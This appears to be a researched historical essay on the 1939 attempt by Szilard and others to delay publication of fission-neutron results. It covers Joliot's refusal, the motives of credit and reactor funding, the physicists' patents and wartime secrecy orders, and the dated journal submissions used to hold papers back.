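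Fermi was not convinced, and he and Szilard agreed to leave the decision to Pegram, the head of the department. While Pegram hesitated, Rabi warned Szilard that no one else in the Columbia group wanted to withhold the papers, and that if he persisted his position would become difficult and eventually impossible. Szilard was only a guest at Columbia, and his three months there would end on 1 June. By insisting on silence, he was in immediate danger of losing his laboratory, whereas publishing would have pleased his hosts.

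Szilard's recollections and the telegrams give different reasons for Pegram's decision to publish. Szilard recalled Pegram telling him later that the decision rested on a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. At the time, Szilard cabled Joliot that "having received your cable" Columbia had just decided to publish. The two accounts are compatible, since Pegram may already have thought the secret was leaking when the French refusal arrived. But the telegram is better evidence of what decided the matter, and Weart agrees that Joliot's answer doomed the scheme.

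### The reply from Paris

In a telegram of 31 March, Weisskopf asked the French to send their papers to journals but delay the printing. Halban, Joliot and Kowarski answered on 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. The week before, they had learned that on 24 February Science Service had told the American press about Roberts's work in Washington.

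Szilard cabled back that Roberts had seen only delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Roberts's group had now promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French were willing to delay their papers too. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

His letter of 19 April gives the fullest account of his reasons from the time. He wrote that the request had embarrassed him very much, since he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's motives. But he said that his group and the people Szilard had warned were not the only ones working on the question, and that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained how fission might release energy. He said these were the only reasons for his last cable. He supported an agreement in principle, but said that to be effective it would have to cover every laboratory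 capable of working on the subject.

Joliot wrote nothing here about credit or money. Both come from Weart's reconstruction, which also includes a belief in openness and the conviction that bombs were a long way off. Weart based it on Kowarski's 1967 testimony, two books published in the 1960s, and the long *Oral history interview with Lew Kowarski*, which dates from 1969 to 1971. Joliot, who made the decision, left one explanation, addressed to a competitor. Much of the rest comes from Kowarski, his junior colleague, who supplied it after Joliot's death in 1958.

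### Was the secret already out?

The leak the French complained about began with Robert Potter, a writer for Science Service who kept in touch with the Columbia physicists and shared their excitement. He gave his 24 February release a headline about an explosive chain reaction. Potter noted that Roberts's neutrons might not be enough for one, but he quoted Fermi as saying the possibility was certainly there.

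The release of 16 March, which mentioned a French "confirmation", was worse from the French point of view because readers would have thought the Americans had made the discovery three weeks earlier. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen a copy. The cable of 5 April fits this, because it gives the date of the February release, which the March release also mentions.

If the French did see it, they could have objected for two reasons. It suggested that the important facts were leaking out in America, which would make their own silence pointless. It also credited their discovery to somebody else, and another paper in *Nature* was the obvious way to reclaim the credit. Their cable mentioned only the leak. But when Szilard explained that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that his group would cooperate, Joliot's answer did not change. So Roberts's work cannot have been the decisive reason,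 although Smyth, in the official American history, also attributes the refusal to a letter that was already in print.

Joliot was right in his wider claim that journals and newspapers had already explained the energy to be had from fission, and by April anybody could read that a chain reaction might be possible. But the French were about to publish something new and worth withholding, an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. According to Weart, this estimate led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and in Germany it prompted one letter to the Ministry of Education and another to the War Office. The newspaper stories of February and March had not stirred officials in this way.

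### Doubt about the others

According to Weart, the French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. As far as they knew, two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. They might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written in support, but Fermi's one letter to them had given the opposite impression.

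Their doubt was reasonable given what they knew, but the agreement was closer to completion than they realised. Roberts's group had promised to withhold further results, two leading British physicists had offered their support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was ready to put newcomers in touch with the organisers. Weart thinks the plan mainly lacked French consent. If Joliot's condition meant that every laboratory capable of the work had to join, it would also have included laboratories in Germany, and the agreement was meant to keep the results from them.

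Joliot, like Bohr and Fermi, had a further reason to think silence would fail. The organisers proposed to circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The French doubted that all these copies could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew already that chain reactions were important.

These doubts explain why Joliot expected silence to achieve nothing, but not why he refused to try it. People may still take a precaution they think is useless if they lose nothing by it. But if Joliot withheld his paper and another laboratory published, the Germans would have the number anyway and his group would lose the credit for it. Because priority mattered, his doubt about the other laboratories became a reason to publish quickly.

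### Money for a reactor

The French feared being eclipsed partly for practical reasons. Joliot and his colleagues meant to develop nuclear power, and Weart reports that they worried about having trouble raising money for this if others published the discoveries first. A government or company that knew little nuclear physics would naturally turn to the group credited with the discoveries.

Joliot had recently built up a new laboratory at the Collège de France, and he already had a promising industrial partner in Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium ore in the Congo. Its radium business had grown out of the discoveries of Joliot's mother-in-law, Marie Curie. Kowarski remembered that Joliot went to Brussels to see the company and reached first agreements on future industrial work. The visit shows that the plans for a reactor were more than a later excuse, but Kowarski gave no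 date for it, so it cannot show what Joliot stood to lose on 5 April.

The French risked losing reactor business as well as a place in the history of physics. The business would have been hard to recover. Historians can correct a mistake about priority decades later, but by then companies would already have bought reactors from someone else.

Their belief that a bomb was remote also made silence harder to justify, since it would delay an industry that seemed within reach only to prevent a weapon that nobody would build for many years. Weart points out that they were right about the kind of bomb they had in mind. A physicist who hoped to build reactors had an interest in believing that a bomb was remote, but Fermi and Bohr believed it too, and they didn't need French money.

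### How far Joliot believed in openness

Weart also gives weight to Joliot's strong belief in the international fellowship of scientists, citing Joliot's own writings. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. Yet he called the proposal very reasonable in one message and accepted the idea of an agreement in another. He may have meant this as more than politeness, because he stopped publishing on fission when war began. He seems to have strongly preferred openness but been willing to set it aside for a good enough reason. Fermi had treated openness in much the same way when he gave in to the majority.

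Joliot did not mention credit as a motive in his letter, but this proves little, since few scientists would tell a rival that they were publishing to stay ahead of him. In the same letter that explained why he could not keep a secret, he took care that Szilard got credit. He began by thanking Szilard for a note on the release of neutrons, enclosed the manuscript that his own group had sent to *Nature*, and regretted that it was too late to add a reference to Szilard's work. He promised to cite it in a forthcoming general article.

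### Physicists without a name

Joliot and Fermi could both have survived the loss of a discovery. Several of the people who worked with them were much less secure.

Kowarski was thirty-two in March 1939 and had been a full-time scientist for about eighteen months. He had trained as a chemical engineer in Lyon and spent years working half-days for a firm that made gas pipes and doing unpaid research in the afternoons. Research scholarships for foreigners were extremely hard to get in Paris, and he did not get one. In 1936 Joliot took him on as a part-time secretary, and colleagues called him "la petite dactylo de Monsieur Joliot" (Monsieur Joliot's little typist). He received three-eighths of a scholarship in 1937 and two-thirds of one in 1938, and kept the secretary's job to make up the rest. By his own account, only a few specialists in crystal growth knew his name.

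Kowarski joined the fission work by accident. Joliot first asked Halban to help him look for neutrons. While Halban was away skiing, Kowarski suggested to Joliot that they could recognise the new neutrons by their speed. Kowarski said that Joliot was scrupulous about such things and felt he could no longer leave out someone who had contributed an idea. Joliot put him on the team, and so Kowarski's name went on the letter to *Nature*.

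Halban stood somewhere between the two. Kowarski remembered him as rather rich, well known in society, and already a rising scientist with several publications. Halban's son, in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Philippe Halban's Interview*, describes him as a junior member of Joliot's group, in effect on his first or second postdoctoral post, but with his name on the main papers. Kowarski later had a long quarrel with Halban, which may have colored his remarks on Halban's money and social standing. In a May 1970 session of the American Institute of Physics' *Lew Kowarski*, he warned that his interviews gave too much space to such controversies. Both accounts agree that Halban had yet to establish himself.

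Kowarski said his standing "changed completely" within weeks of the first result. He became a frequent guest at Joliot's house, where he joined weekend discussions about how to build a reactor. The three of them joked about whether they would win the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry first, and somebody suggested the Peace Prize, saying fission would make war impossible.

Some of this did not depend on publication. Joliot knew what Kowarski had done and would have valued it even without a paper. Kowarski's experience with gas pipes also proved useful, because neutrons spread through a large mass of material much as a gas does. Publication mattered more to people outside the laboratory, such as the committees that awarded scholarships and posts. An unpublished discovery would have done little to persuade them to support Kowarski, who had an unusual career and did not become a French citizen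 until November 1939. Waiting to publish might have seriously harmed someone in his position even if no rival had published.

At Columbia, Fermi's student Herbert Anderson had taken part in the first American detection of fission fragments and co-authored the March paper on fission neutrons. A student needs a thesis and publications to get a first post, and in 1940 Szilard asked Anderson to hold back his thesis as well.

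Nobody reports that Joliot mentioned his assistants' careers when he refused. The evidence that junior physicists objected to secrecy for the sake of their careers is indirect and comes from Columbia. After the Uranium Committee was formed, Szilard raised secrecy with its chairman, Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard wrote that for a physicist who had not yet made a name, "refraining from publication means a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without some compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, which might require a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia.

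Judging by Hill and Stein's figures for structural biologists, Szilard was probably right about who would lose most. But extra pay would have covered only part of their loss. It could replace income while they withheld results, but it could not give a young physicist a reputation or restore credit for a discovery that a rival had published in the meantime. The fund's managers would also have needed to know the secrets to decide which unpublished results deserved payment.

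The committee remained almost inactive and left such questions to the physicists. Kowarski's later career suggests what might have worked better. From 1940 he worked in secret at Cambridge, becoming Halban's deputy, and in 1944 he moved to the British and Canadian project in Montreal. After the war he directed the building of the first French reactor. He could make a career without publishing because senior physicists inside the project knew his work and gave him larger responsibilities. In the spring of 1939 no such project existed, and a young physicist who kept quiet would have had only his professor to vouch for him.

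### How much credit explains

At the top of the two groups, the physicist who most needed credit was the one who favored secrecy. Szilard had no job and wanted to keep results secret, while Fermi and Joliot had Nobel Prizes and wanted to publish. This suggests that credit was not the main reason why individuals opposed secrecy. Szilard did have other ways to claim his ideas, including patents, but he held to his view even when it threatened his place at Columbia. He and Fermi disagreed because they estimated the danger differently.

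Credit explains more when we compare the physicists who shared Fermi's low estimate. Szilard and his friends approached several of them within a few weeks, and not all of them had an unpublished result they could lose credit for.

| Physicists | Unpublished result at stake | How Szilard's circle reached them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr | None on fission neutrons | In person | Agreed, with strong doubts |
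| Blackett and John Cockcroft, in Britain | None on fission neutrons | By cable | Agreed promptly |
| Fermi | Two neutrons per fission | In person | Agreed to a delay, then wanted to publish once the French had |
| Joliot | Three to four neutrons per fission | By cable | Refused |

Bohr shared Joliot's doubts about the bomb and about secrecy, and pointed out that the matter was already public, but he still agreed to the proposal to withhold results. He drafted a letter asking his colleagues in Copenhagen to check with him before they published anything on the subject, though he apparently did not post it straight away. He had little to lose by agreeing, since his institute had no count of fission neutrons ready to publish. Joliot had a finished result, and he refused. The difference suggests that Joliot might have agreed too if he had had less to lose.

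Fermi's case makes this less certain. He had as much to lose in March as Joliot did, and he accepted a delay for as long as he thought there was a secret to keep. But he had argued it out with Szilard and Teller in person and could see that they meant to keep their word, while Joliot had a telegram from Weisskopf, whom he knew only as a friend of Halban's. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having a result to lose from the effect of distance. Most likely each strengthened the other, because a laboratory with a discovery to protect needs more assurance about its partners, and Joliot got very little from the New York cables.

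The French group stopped publishing when war broke out in September 1939, although it still wanted recognition and still hoped to build a reactor. The danger was now immediate, British and German physicists were also falling silent, and money was less of an obstacle because the French government had begun to take an interest in the work. These changes came at about the same time, so the episode cannot show which mattered most. It does show that the desire for priority was not strong enough to keep Joliot publishing whatever the circumstances. The same was true in America, where Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, accepted censorship in June 1940 and said that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

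The most likely explanation for Joliot's refusal in April is therefore that he saw little danger and expected the secret to get out anyway, so he would not accept even a moderate loss of credit and money. If he had been sure of his priority, he might have agreed as Bohr did, without believing that withholding results would do much good.

The French began withholding their results in September 1939, but nobody in New York could be sure of this. Seven months later, in April 1940, Szilard drafted new letters to Joliot, asking whether the war had changed his policy on publication. Szilard was inclined to delay papers on uranium. He wrote that if he heard the French were doing so, he could perhaps raise the question again with his colleagues in America.

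## Patents as a motive, a means of control and a source of suspicion

Physicists in 1939 could lose money as well as credit to a rival. Szilard and the Paris group both applied for patents on ways of releasing nuclear energy, and patent law gave them reasons to keep quiet or to make their work public that differed from their reasons as scientists.

### How a patent treats time

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor must describe it fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes the description when it grants the patent. The invention must also be new, so an examiner compares each claim with what was already in print on the priority date, usually the day the inventor first filed an application.

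Inventors do best to keep quiet until they have filed a patent application, and can talk freely afterwards. Drafting one may take only a few weeks, and waiting longer is risky because a rival might file first or publish something that makes the invention unpatentable. An inventor's own paper could also do this under French law, but American law in early 1939 disregarded such a paper if it was less than two years old. Under an international convention, inventors who had filed in one country had a year to file in others and keep the original filing date.

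Szilard ran into these rules in April 1938, when an examiner at the US Patent Office finally rejected an application he had filed on 11 March 1935 for an apparatus to transmute elements with neutrons. Among the publications the examiner cited against him was one in *Nature*. The examiner told him he could overcome it with a certified copy of his British application, since the publication would not count if the British filing came first. But this would not have saved the application, because the examiner had found the same ideas in two other journals and also objected that claims should not be so broad that they merely state the desired result.

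### What patents meant to physicists

Fermi had used the patent system well before he came to Columbia. In October 1934 his group in Rome discovered that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at making ordinary elements radioactive. The group filed for an Italian patent within a week, on 26 October. Galvez-Behar (2016), in *Managing Scientific Patenting in French Research Organizations (1916–1951)*, records that they filed in the United States on 3 October 1935 and in France on 26 October, the last day they could claim the Italian filing date.

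Drawing on Simone Turchetti's article *The invisible businessman* (2006), Galvez-Behar describes patents as one of the tools nuclear physicists used to compete in the 1930s. The Rome group's patent was slow to earn money. Five years later, according to Delime's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (2022), the group was still in long legal proceedings to assert its rights against industrial companies. But the patent had required Fermi to keep a secret for no more than a few days. Because an inventor who has filed for a patent loses nothing by publishing, he could argue for openness in March 1939 as an experienced patent holder.

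Some French physicists were less comfortable with patents, especially where secrets were involved. Galvez-Behar describes the embarrassment of Paul Langevin, who worked on submarine detection during the First World War. In 1918 an officer who worked with him arranged a joint patent application with a private radio company. The army's wireless service, which had given Langevin confidential information, protested strongly. Langevin told the company's president that the application had to be withdrawn, because it looked as if he had used defence secrets for personal gain. Physicists who combined secrecy with patents could easily attract this suspicion, as Szilard did.

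### Szilard's secret patent

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on a chain reaction carried by neutrons. In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that this was not the first patent on the atomic bomb, as it is sometimes called, because nobody had discovered fission and Szilard did not know which element, if any, would sustain such a reaction. His worked examples used beryllium and carbon, and relied on heavier kinds of neutron that he only assumed existed. He came closer to the truth in a passage he later removed, which named uranium and thorium as elements that might release energy this way.

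Szilard wanted to keep the patent secret. British law allowed the government to leave an invention unpublished if the inventor assigned it to one of the armed services, so he assigned his to the Admiralty. The Patent Office accepted the patent in 1936 but did not publish it until 1949. Szilard had established the date of his idea without disclosing it, but he had given up control of the patent, and other physicists could not credit him for something they had not seen.

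Some of Szilard's British colleagues suspected that he was after money. They had some reason to, since he took out several patents and, as Delime recounts, tried in 1934 to bring leading physicists, including Fermi, Cockcroft and Joliot, into a company that would manage the income from their patents. In March 1936 he wrote to Fermi that he was taking out patents only so that he could hand them to a third party if they proved useful, which would ensure that the money went back into research. In 1939 he and his friends asked Fermi, Cockcroft and Joliot to keep quiet about fission. The three may have remembered him as a man with business schemes, though there is no direct evidence that this affected their answers.

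By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann had made their discovery only days earlier, and he did not yet know of it. After he heard about fission, he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939 and again by letter on 2 February, the same date as his letter to Joliot about withholding results. On 20 March, a day or so after he, Fermi and Teller agreed in Washington to delay the Columbia papers, he filed a new American patent application for an apparatus for nuclear transmutation.

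Fear of a German bomb explains why Szilard kept asking for silence much better than his patents do, although these dates alone might suggest a patent motive. He had already signed the British patent over to the government, and once he had an American filing date, he no longer needed silence to protect whatever that application covered. He still asked for silence throughout the spring and again in 1940, and he abandoned the American application in April 1941. Patents could still have been a motive if he wanted to protect later inventions.

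In Paris, Kowarski thought the physicists asking for silence had a different motive. To him, they obviously wanted the French to lose their lead. Delime reports that he pointed out to Joliot that only a "golden circle" of Central European physicists favored silence: Weisskopf, Szilard, Wigner and Teller. He also resented that Weisskopf had sent the request to Joliot through Halban, which he considered disrespectful. Kowarski was recalling this thirty years later, and he did not mention Szilard's patents. But a proposal for silence is easy to distrust when it comes from competitors, and the French could not know what Szilard was filing in America.

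### Why the French applied for patents

Joliot at first opposed patenting the group's work. According to Delime, Joliot was a socialist with increasing sympathy for the Communists, and he thought it wrong to profit from his research. Delime also points to his training at the Radium Institute, where, according to Joliot's colleague Bertrand Goldschmidt, the Curies had always left practical applications to others. Galvez-Behar notes, however, that Pierre Curie had taken out patents early in his career.

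Two colleagues changed Joliot's mind. Halban came from a German-speaking scientific culture in which chemists had long worked closely with industry, and he made no secret that he would be glad to get rich. Francis Perrin, the theorist who helped the group calculate how much uranium a chain reaction would need, wanted to protect the research from industry. He feared that rich companies, perhaps foreign ones, would patent details and use those patents to block further work. A French public body could prevent this by holding the main patents. Perrin was a socialist too, but he appealed to Joliot's patriotism.

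Kowarski objected to what he called getting their hands dirty. He also remembered telling the others that patents would be useless, because either their ideas were too incomplete to patent or nuclear energy would prove too important for patent law to govern. The prediction was shrewd, but he recounted it in 1969, ten years after an American court had ruled the group's description incomplete.

Joliot agreed to patents on condition that any income went to research. The four men assigned their rights to the Caisse nationale de la recherche scientifique, the state research fund that had paid for the work. A committee that included all four was to distribute at least half the income to research teams. In a report on French research that year, Jean Ullmo proposed a similar division between money and credit for all state-funded researchers, in which the state would own the patent while the "scientific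 property" of the discovery stayed with its author.

The fund filed three applications in the first week of May 1939.

| Filed in France | Subject | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Producing energy | A reactor in which a moderator slows the neutrons and a reflector around the uranium sends escaping ones back |
| 2 May | Controlling the reaction | Inserting and removing neutron absorbers, or moving the fuel or the reflector |
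| 4 May | Explosive charges | The principle of a fission bomb |

In *This Week in Nuclear History*, Wellerstein considers the first of these not quite perfect but pretty good for 1939. The inventors suggested heavy water as a moderator, proposed thorium as an alternative to uranium and outlined how the heat could raise steam, but they gave no quantities. The British version includes the term "critical mass", the minimum amount needed for a self-sustaining reaction, although Wellerstein warns that the term may be a later addition. The inventors wrote that gradual experiments would make this amount easy to estimate.

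### Did patents influence the refusal in April?

On 5 and 7 April, more than three weeks before the fund filed the first patent, Joliot refused to delay publication. But plans for a patent can affect a decision well before anyone files, and Delime says that the group was thinking about industrial applications, and so about patents, by the end of March. If so, the group was already considering patents when the telegrams arrived.

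But an interest in patents should have made the French more willing to wait. The scheme proposed from New York would have delayed only their papers, so they could have filed quietly in Paris and published later with their patents secure. Instead, their letter on the number of neutrons came out on 22 April, nine days before their first patent application. This was a risk under French law, because anything in the letter that disclosed the invention could have been used against their patents.

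The risk was probably small, because they had published a measurement and their later patent claims covered a set of devices. They might even have seen publication as a defence, since a rival cannot patent an idea that is already in print. This would have suited Perrin, who wanted to stop companies from blocking the field. But there is no record that he or anyone else in the group made this argument in April, and an early patent application would have protected them better.

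The order of events also makes it less likely that patents influenced the refusal. Kowarski recalled that Perrin first raised the subject of patents by telling the others they now had proof that a chain reaction was possible. That proof was the group's count of fission neutrons, which was ready by about 7 April. On this account, the conversation took place at about the time of the refusal or after it, and Joliot still had to be persuaded. He seems to have begun business talks later still, since Delime dates his visit to Union Minière in Brussels to 8 May, four days after the last of the three patent filings. On 13 May the company agreed in outline to supply five tonnes of uranium oxide for a first trial, and fifty more if it succeeded. Galvez-Behar thinks the overlap between the patents and the negotiations was no coincidence, since patents gave both sides some security.

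It is unclear from the evidence when Joliot first thought seriously about patents. Delime relies mainly on Halban's testimony of 1957 and on interviews with Kowarski in 1969 and Perrin in 1973. Halban was testifying at a hearing about payment for patents, as Kowarski did ten years later, so he had good reason to remember an early interest in them. Joliot did not mention patents when he explained his refusal to Szilard on 19 April, but telling a competitor about an invention he had not yet applied to patent would have been foolish. Joliot and his colleagues also hoped to build an industry, which would have made them impatient with secrecy even without patents, and nothing suggests that they published in order to obtain one.

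On 30 April and 1 May 1940, with France at war, Halban, Joliot and Kowarski filed two more patent applications in their own names, one on enriching uranium in its rare isotope and the other on arranging the uranium and moderator in separate pieces. Because both applications remained secret, the inventors no longer had to choose between establishing a claim and withholding the idea.

### Patents inside a secret project

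Halban and Kowarski brought their patent rights to England in June 1940. Within days they consulted a patent attorney, hoping to refile the French applications in Britain in case the originals were lost in the war. By April 1942 the group had thirteen patents or applications. The British government would not move the team to North America until it had settled who owned the patents, and Halban and Kowarski did not sign their final contracts until September 1942. George Thomson, who led the early British work on the bomb, called the pursuit of patents "a most unmitigated nuisance".

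Halban also used patents to manage people. The chemist Jules Guéron remembered being named as a co-inventor on one application, then finding his name replaced by that of R. Newell, an engineer from the chemical company ICI whom Halban wanted to please. According to Guéron, Newell had had nothing to do with the invention. Other members of the team told similar stories, but several of them had quarrelled with Halban, so their accounts may be unfair. Because the project was secret, nobody could publish papers, and being named on a patent was one of the few formal marks of credit available. Outsiders could not check whether the right people had received it.

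Joliot came to value patents for their bargaining power. In 1947 he said the French nuclear patents had been worth their cost of three or four million francs, even if they never earned anything, because France could use them in discussions with other countries.

### Secrecy orders

Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, saw this bargaining power as a threat. On 7 March 1942 he wrote to Conway Coe, the US Commissioner of Patents, asking to discuss "a special field of some difficulty" and two applications by Joliot and Halban, which were the American versions of the first two patents of May 1939.

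Wellerstein explains why they worried him. If the Patent Office granted them, it would have to publish the description of a reactor, including warnings about explosions, when President Roosevelt was demanding absolute secrecy. The patents would also give foreigners a claim on the technology, while Joliot was living in occupied Paris and Halban was working for the British. But if the government fought the applications in court, it would have to discuss nuclear energy in public.

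Coe proposed a secrecy order, which stops the Patent Office from publishing or granting an application while it is in force. Congress had created this power in the First World War, when it was worried about submarines, and had strengthened it for the Second. The application keeps its filing date, but disputes about who was first or what the government owes for using the invention have to wait until the order ends. Bush had the French applications declared secret and began to consider hiring a full-time patent censor.

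The government then used the same power for its own inventions. By January 1947 the bomb project's patent office had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 secret applications. Wellerstein describes this as an attempt to secure a monopoly over the whole field. It was partly meant to stop scientists from using their inventions to influence government policy, as Szilard tried to do. The patent he took out in 1934 to keep a dangerous idea secret had left him free to speak about policy, and he later hoped that his rights in the reactor would give him more say in how the project was run. General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, told him to sign them over or leave. By 1944 Szilard had signed, having decided that he could achieve even less from outside.

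Fermi and Szilard's reactor patent was filed on 19 December 1944 and granted on 17 May 1955. It ran to 58 pages and covered several designs in detail. The Patent Office later read the patent so broadly that it refused to grant the Atomic Energy Commission patents on americium and curium, two artificial elements, saying that any working uranium reactor would produce them. *Am and Cm—Patents Pending* (Physics Today, 1964) reports that an appeal court overruled the refusal.

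### The French claim in court

The French group did less well. The US Patent Office rejected its two reactor applications of 1939 because, as Judge Martin (1959) explained in *Application of Jean Frederic Joliot et al*, the inventors had not described the reactor fully enough. At the time, the applications belonged to the Alien Property Custodian, the US official who took over foreign property during the war, and nobody challenged the rejections in court. *This Week in Nuclear History* presents a 1959 ruling by the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals as a decision on these applications, but the ruling concerned a later one, for the use of enriched uranium, which the group had first filed in France on 30 April 1940.

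The enriched-uranium application relied on the 1939 applications for its reactor design, so it failed with them. The inventors protested that the Custodian had handled their case badly. Martin answered that if they were right, everything the Custodian had done would be open to challenge forever. The French therefore lost their American claim partly because they had lost control of it during the war.

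In a separate opinion, Judge Giles Rich went further. He accepted that the French inventors might have revealed a great deal to other physicists, but said that patents were for working processes and machines. In his view, the inventors had offered theories and a range of alternatives that might have led to a reactor after much more experiment.

Wellerstein thinks it a little unfair to judge a 1939 application by the standard of reactors that existed twenty years later. He believes that in any other industry, and without the secrecy orders, the applications would probably have been granted when they were filed. Britain did publish both patents in 1948. But the Patent Office had already refused Szilard in 1938, before anyone had a nuclear secret to protect, partly because he claimed a result without saying how to get it. Japan's Supreme Court, which had no wartime secrecy order to defend, also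 rejected a reactor application first filed in France in 1939, in a judgment of January 1969 that the World Intellectual Property Organization publishes in English. The applicant argued that an expert in 1939 could have filled the gaps. The court, which also had the benefit of hindsight, considered what was in print that spring, including papers in *Nature* and from the French Academy of Sciences, and disagreed.

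The French group could not own its idea for reactor control in the United States, but publishing it had made it harder for anyone else to own it there. *Application of Nikola J. Trbojevich* (Smith, 1966) records that the Patent Office rejected four claims by a later inventor on the strength of two earlier patents, one of which was the British version of the French group's patent, dated December 1948.

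### What patents could and could not protect

Patents made silence easier when a government agreed to hold the application in secret. The inventor then did not risk losing priority to a rival who filed or published later. Szilard had this protection in Britain from 1936, and the bomb project's inventors had it during the war. But a secrecy order does not reduce what an inventor loses by waiting, and may increase it. Wellerstein's dates show how long inventors could wait.

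| Invention | Filed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor (Fermi and Szilard) | December 1944 | May 1955 |
| Purifying plutonium (Seaborg, Kennedy and Wahl) | December 1945 | June 1965 |
| Detonator switch for the plutonium bomb (Hornig) | November 1945 | May 1976 |
| Test for damage to nickel by a fluorine gas (Brusie) | September 1945 | July 2004 |

Donald Hornig could not remember anyone telling him that his patent had been granted, and James Brusie died before his was granted. Inventors could be paid before they were recognized. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission paid each of the inventors of the main plutonium processes $100,000, ten years before the patent in the table came out. The payments resembled the compensation Szilard had wanted for young physicists who kept quiet.

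Patents did little to help anyone withhold a result for long unless a government kept the application secret. Once inventors had filed, they no longer had a legal reason to keep quiet, and they had good commercial reasons to tell companies and investors about their inventions. Filing before a dangerous idea could spread also meant filing before anyone knew how to make it work, and the American and Japanese courts faulted the French applications for this. Patents also made the physicists more suspicious of each other's motives when they needed to rely on each other's word.

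A patent could not protect the results that Szilard most wanted to keep secret in the spring of 1939, because nobody can patent a fact about uranium such as the existence or number of fission neutrons. Physicists who withheld such a measurement could protect their claim to it only by getting other scientists to accept the date they had made it, so they turned to journal editors.

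## Sending a paper to a journal for its date and delaying the printing

Journals already recorded the day a manuscript arrived and printed the manuscript some weeks later. Szilard and his friends wanted to extend this delay for as long as a result looked dangerous. In a dated submission, the author sends a paper to a journal to get its received date but asks the editor not to print it yet. American physicists first tried this in March 1939, when it delayed the Columbia letters by two weeks. They used it again in 1941 for the discovery of plutonium, which the *Physical Review* printed five years later.

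### How a dated submission worked

John Tate edited the *Physical Review* from the University of Minnesota, and Madeline Mitchell managed its production at the American Institute of Physics in New York. Their correspondence with Szilard shows that when a manuscript arrived, Tate's office sent the author a printed card with its title and a date.

The editor then held the paper. He could still send it to a referee, which authors had good reason to want, because a received date is worth little if the journal later rejects the paper. Meanwhile the author sent copies to laboratories that had promised to treat their own results the same way. Physicists there could use and criticise the result and later confirm when they had seen it, but they could no longer claim to have found it independently. When the danger had passed, the journal would print the paper with its original received date.

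The telegrams that proposed the scheme in 1939 specified only that printing should wait until it was certain that there were "no harmful consequences" to fear. They didn't name who would judge this, and in 1946 neither the editor nor the authors were sure.

### The plan of 1935

Szilard had worked out part of the scheme before anyone knew of fission. In 1935, according to Weart, he told a professor in Britain that his ideas about chain reactions could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He suggested in a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists show results in the dangerous area only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think any action premature until it was too late.

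As Weart describes it, the plan for a closed circle of laboratories had no way of settling who had discovered what first. In 1939 Szilard and his friends kept the circle and added journals, to which authors would send papers, in Weart's words, "not for publication but to certify priority of discovery".

### The Columbia letters

The first papers handled this way were the two Columbia letters on fission neutrons, which Fermi's and Szilard's teams sent to the *Physical Review* on 16 March 1939. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that both teams asked the journal to wait "a little while", until they could decide whether to keep the results secret. A few days later, in Washington, Fermi agreed to ask for an indefinite delay.

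The journal's own notice describes a much shorter delay. On 28 March Mitchell told Szilard that his letter with Zinn, scheduled for 1 April, would appear on 15 April instead. Three days later the French received a telegram assuring them that the American papers were still on hold. This was true, but at least one of the papers already had a new printing date. Mitchell may have taken the request as a postponement by one issue, or the physicists may have asked for no more than that at first. Unless the physicists wrote to the journal again, they had about two weeks to persuade Joliot.

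### The telegrams of 31 March

Weisskopf signed two telegrams that day, one to Halban in Paris and one to Blackett in Manchester. Both contain the same proposal, to delay printing and circulate manuscripts privately. The texts are in the file of papers that Joliot and Szilard exchanged.

Weisskopf's telegrams to Halban and Blackett open differently. He first asked Halban to tell Joliot that "various physicists" had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared in *Nature*, and only then explained that they had agreed to delay publication. He told Blackett that American physicists had submitted papers on a related subject, but not that they had done so before the French published. Blackett had no result of his own at stake, so Weisskopf did not need to establish priority with him. He was asking the French to keep quiet and telling them in the same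 message that the Americans had a claim to priority.

The claim was accurate by only two days, and it could not make Columbia the first to report that fission released neutrons. *Nature* printed the French note on 18 March, so the journal must have had it before the Columbia physicists posted their letters. The date could show only that they had finished their work before they read the French result. According to Dasgupta and David, a second team usually lacks such proof that it worked independently.

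Columbia had more to gain in credit for estimating the number of neutrons. Szilard and Zinn's letter already contained an estimate, while the French did not send theirs to *Nature* until 7 April. If both groups had joined the scheme and their colleagues had settled priority by received dates, Columbia would have been three weeks ahead. If Joliot had published at once while Columbia waited, most of the credit would probably have gone to Paris. There is no evidence that the French worked this out, and they may not have known that the Columbia letters included an estimate. But a rule that rewards the earliest received date favours those who have already submitted, as the people proposing this one had.

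The scheme also needed the cooperation of the other journals that printed such work. Weisskopf cabled Blackett to ask whether he could get *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* to cooperate, and Blackett replied that he had passed the suggestion on and was waiting for details. Weart explains that nearly every important physics paper in America went through Tate's office, so one editor could carry out most of the scheme there. Neither telegram mentioned the French Academy of Sciences, which also printed papers on fission, or any journal in Germany.

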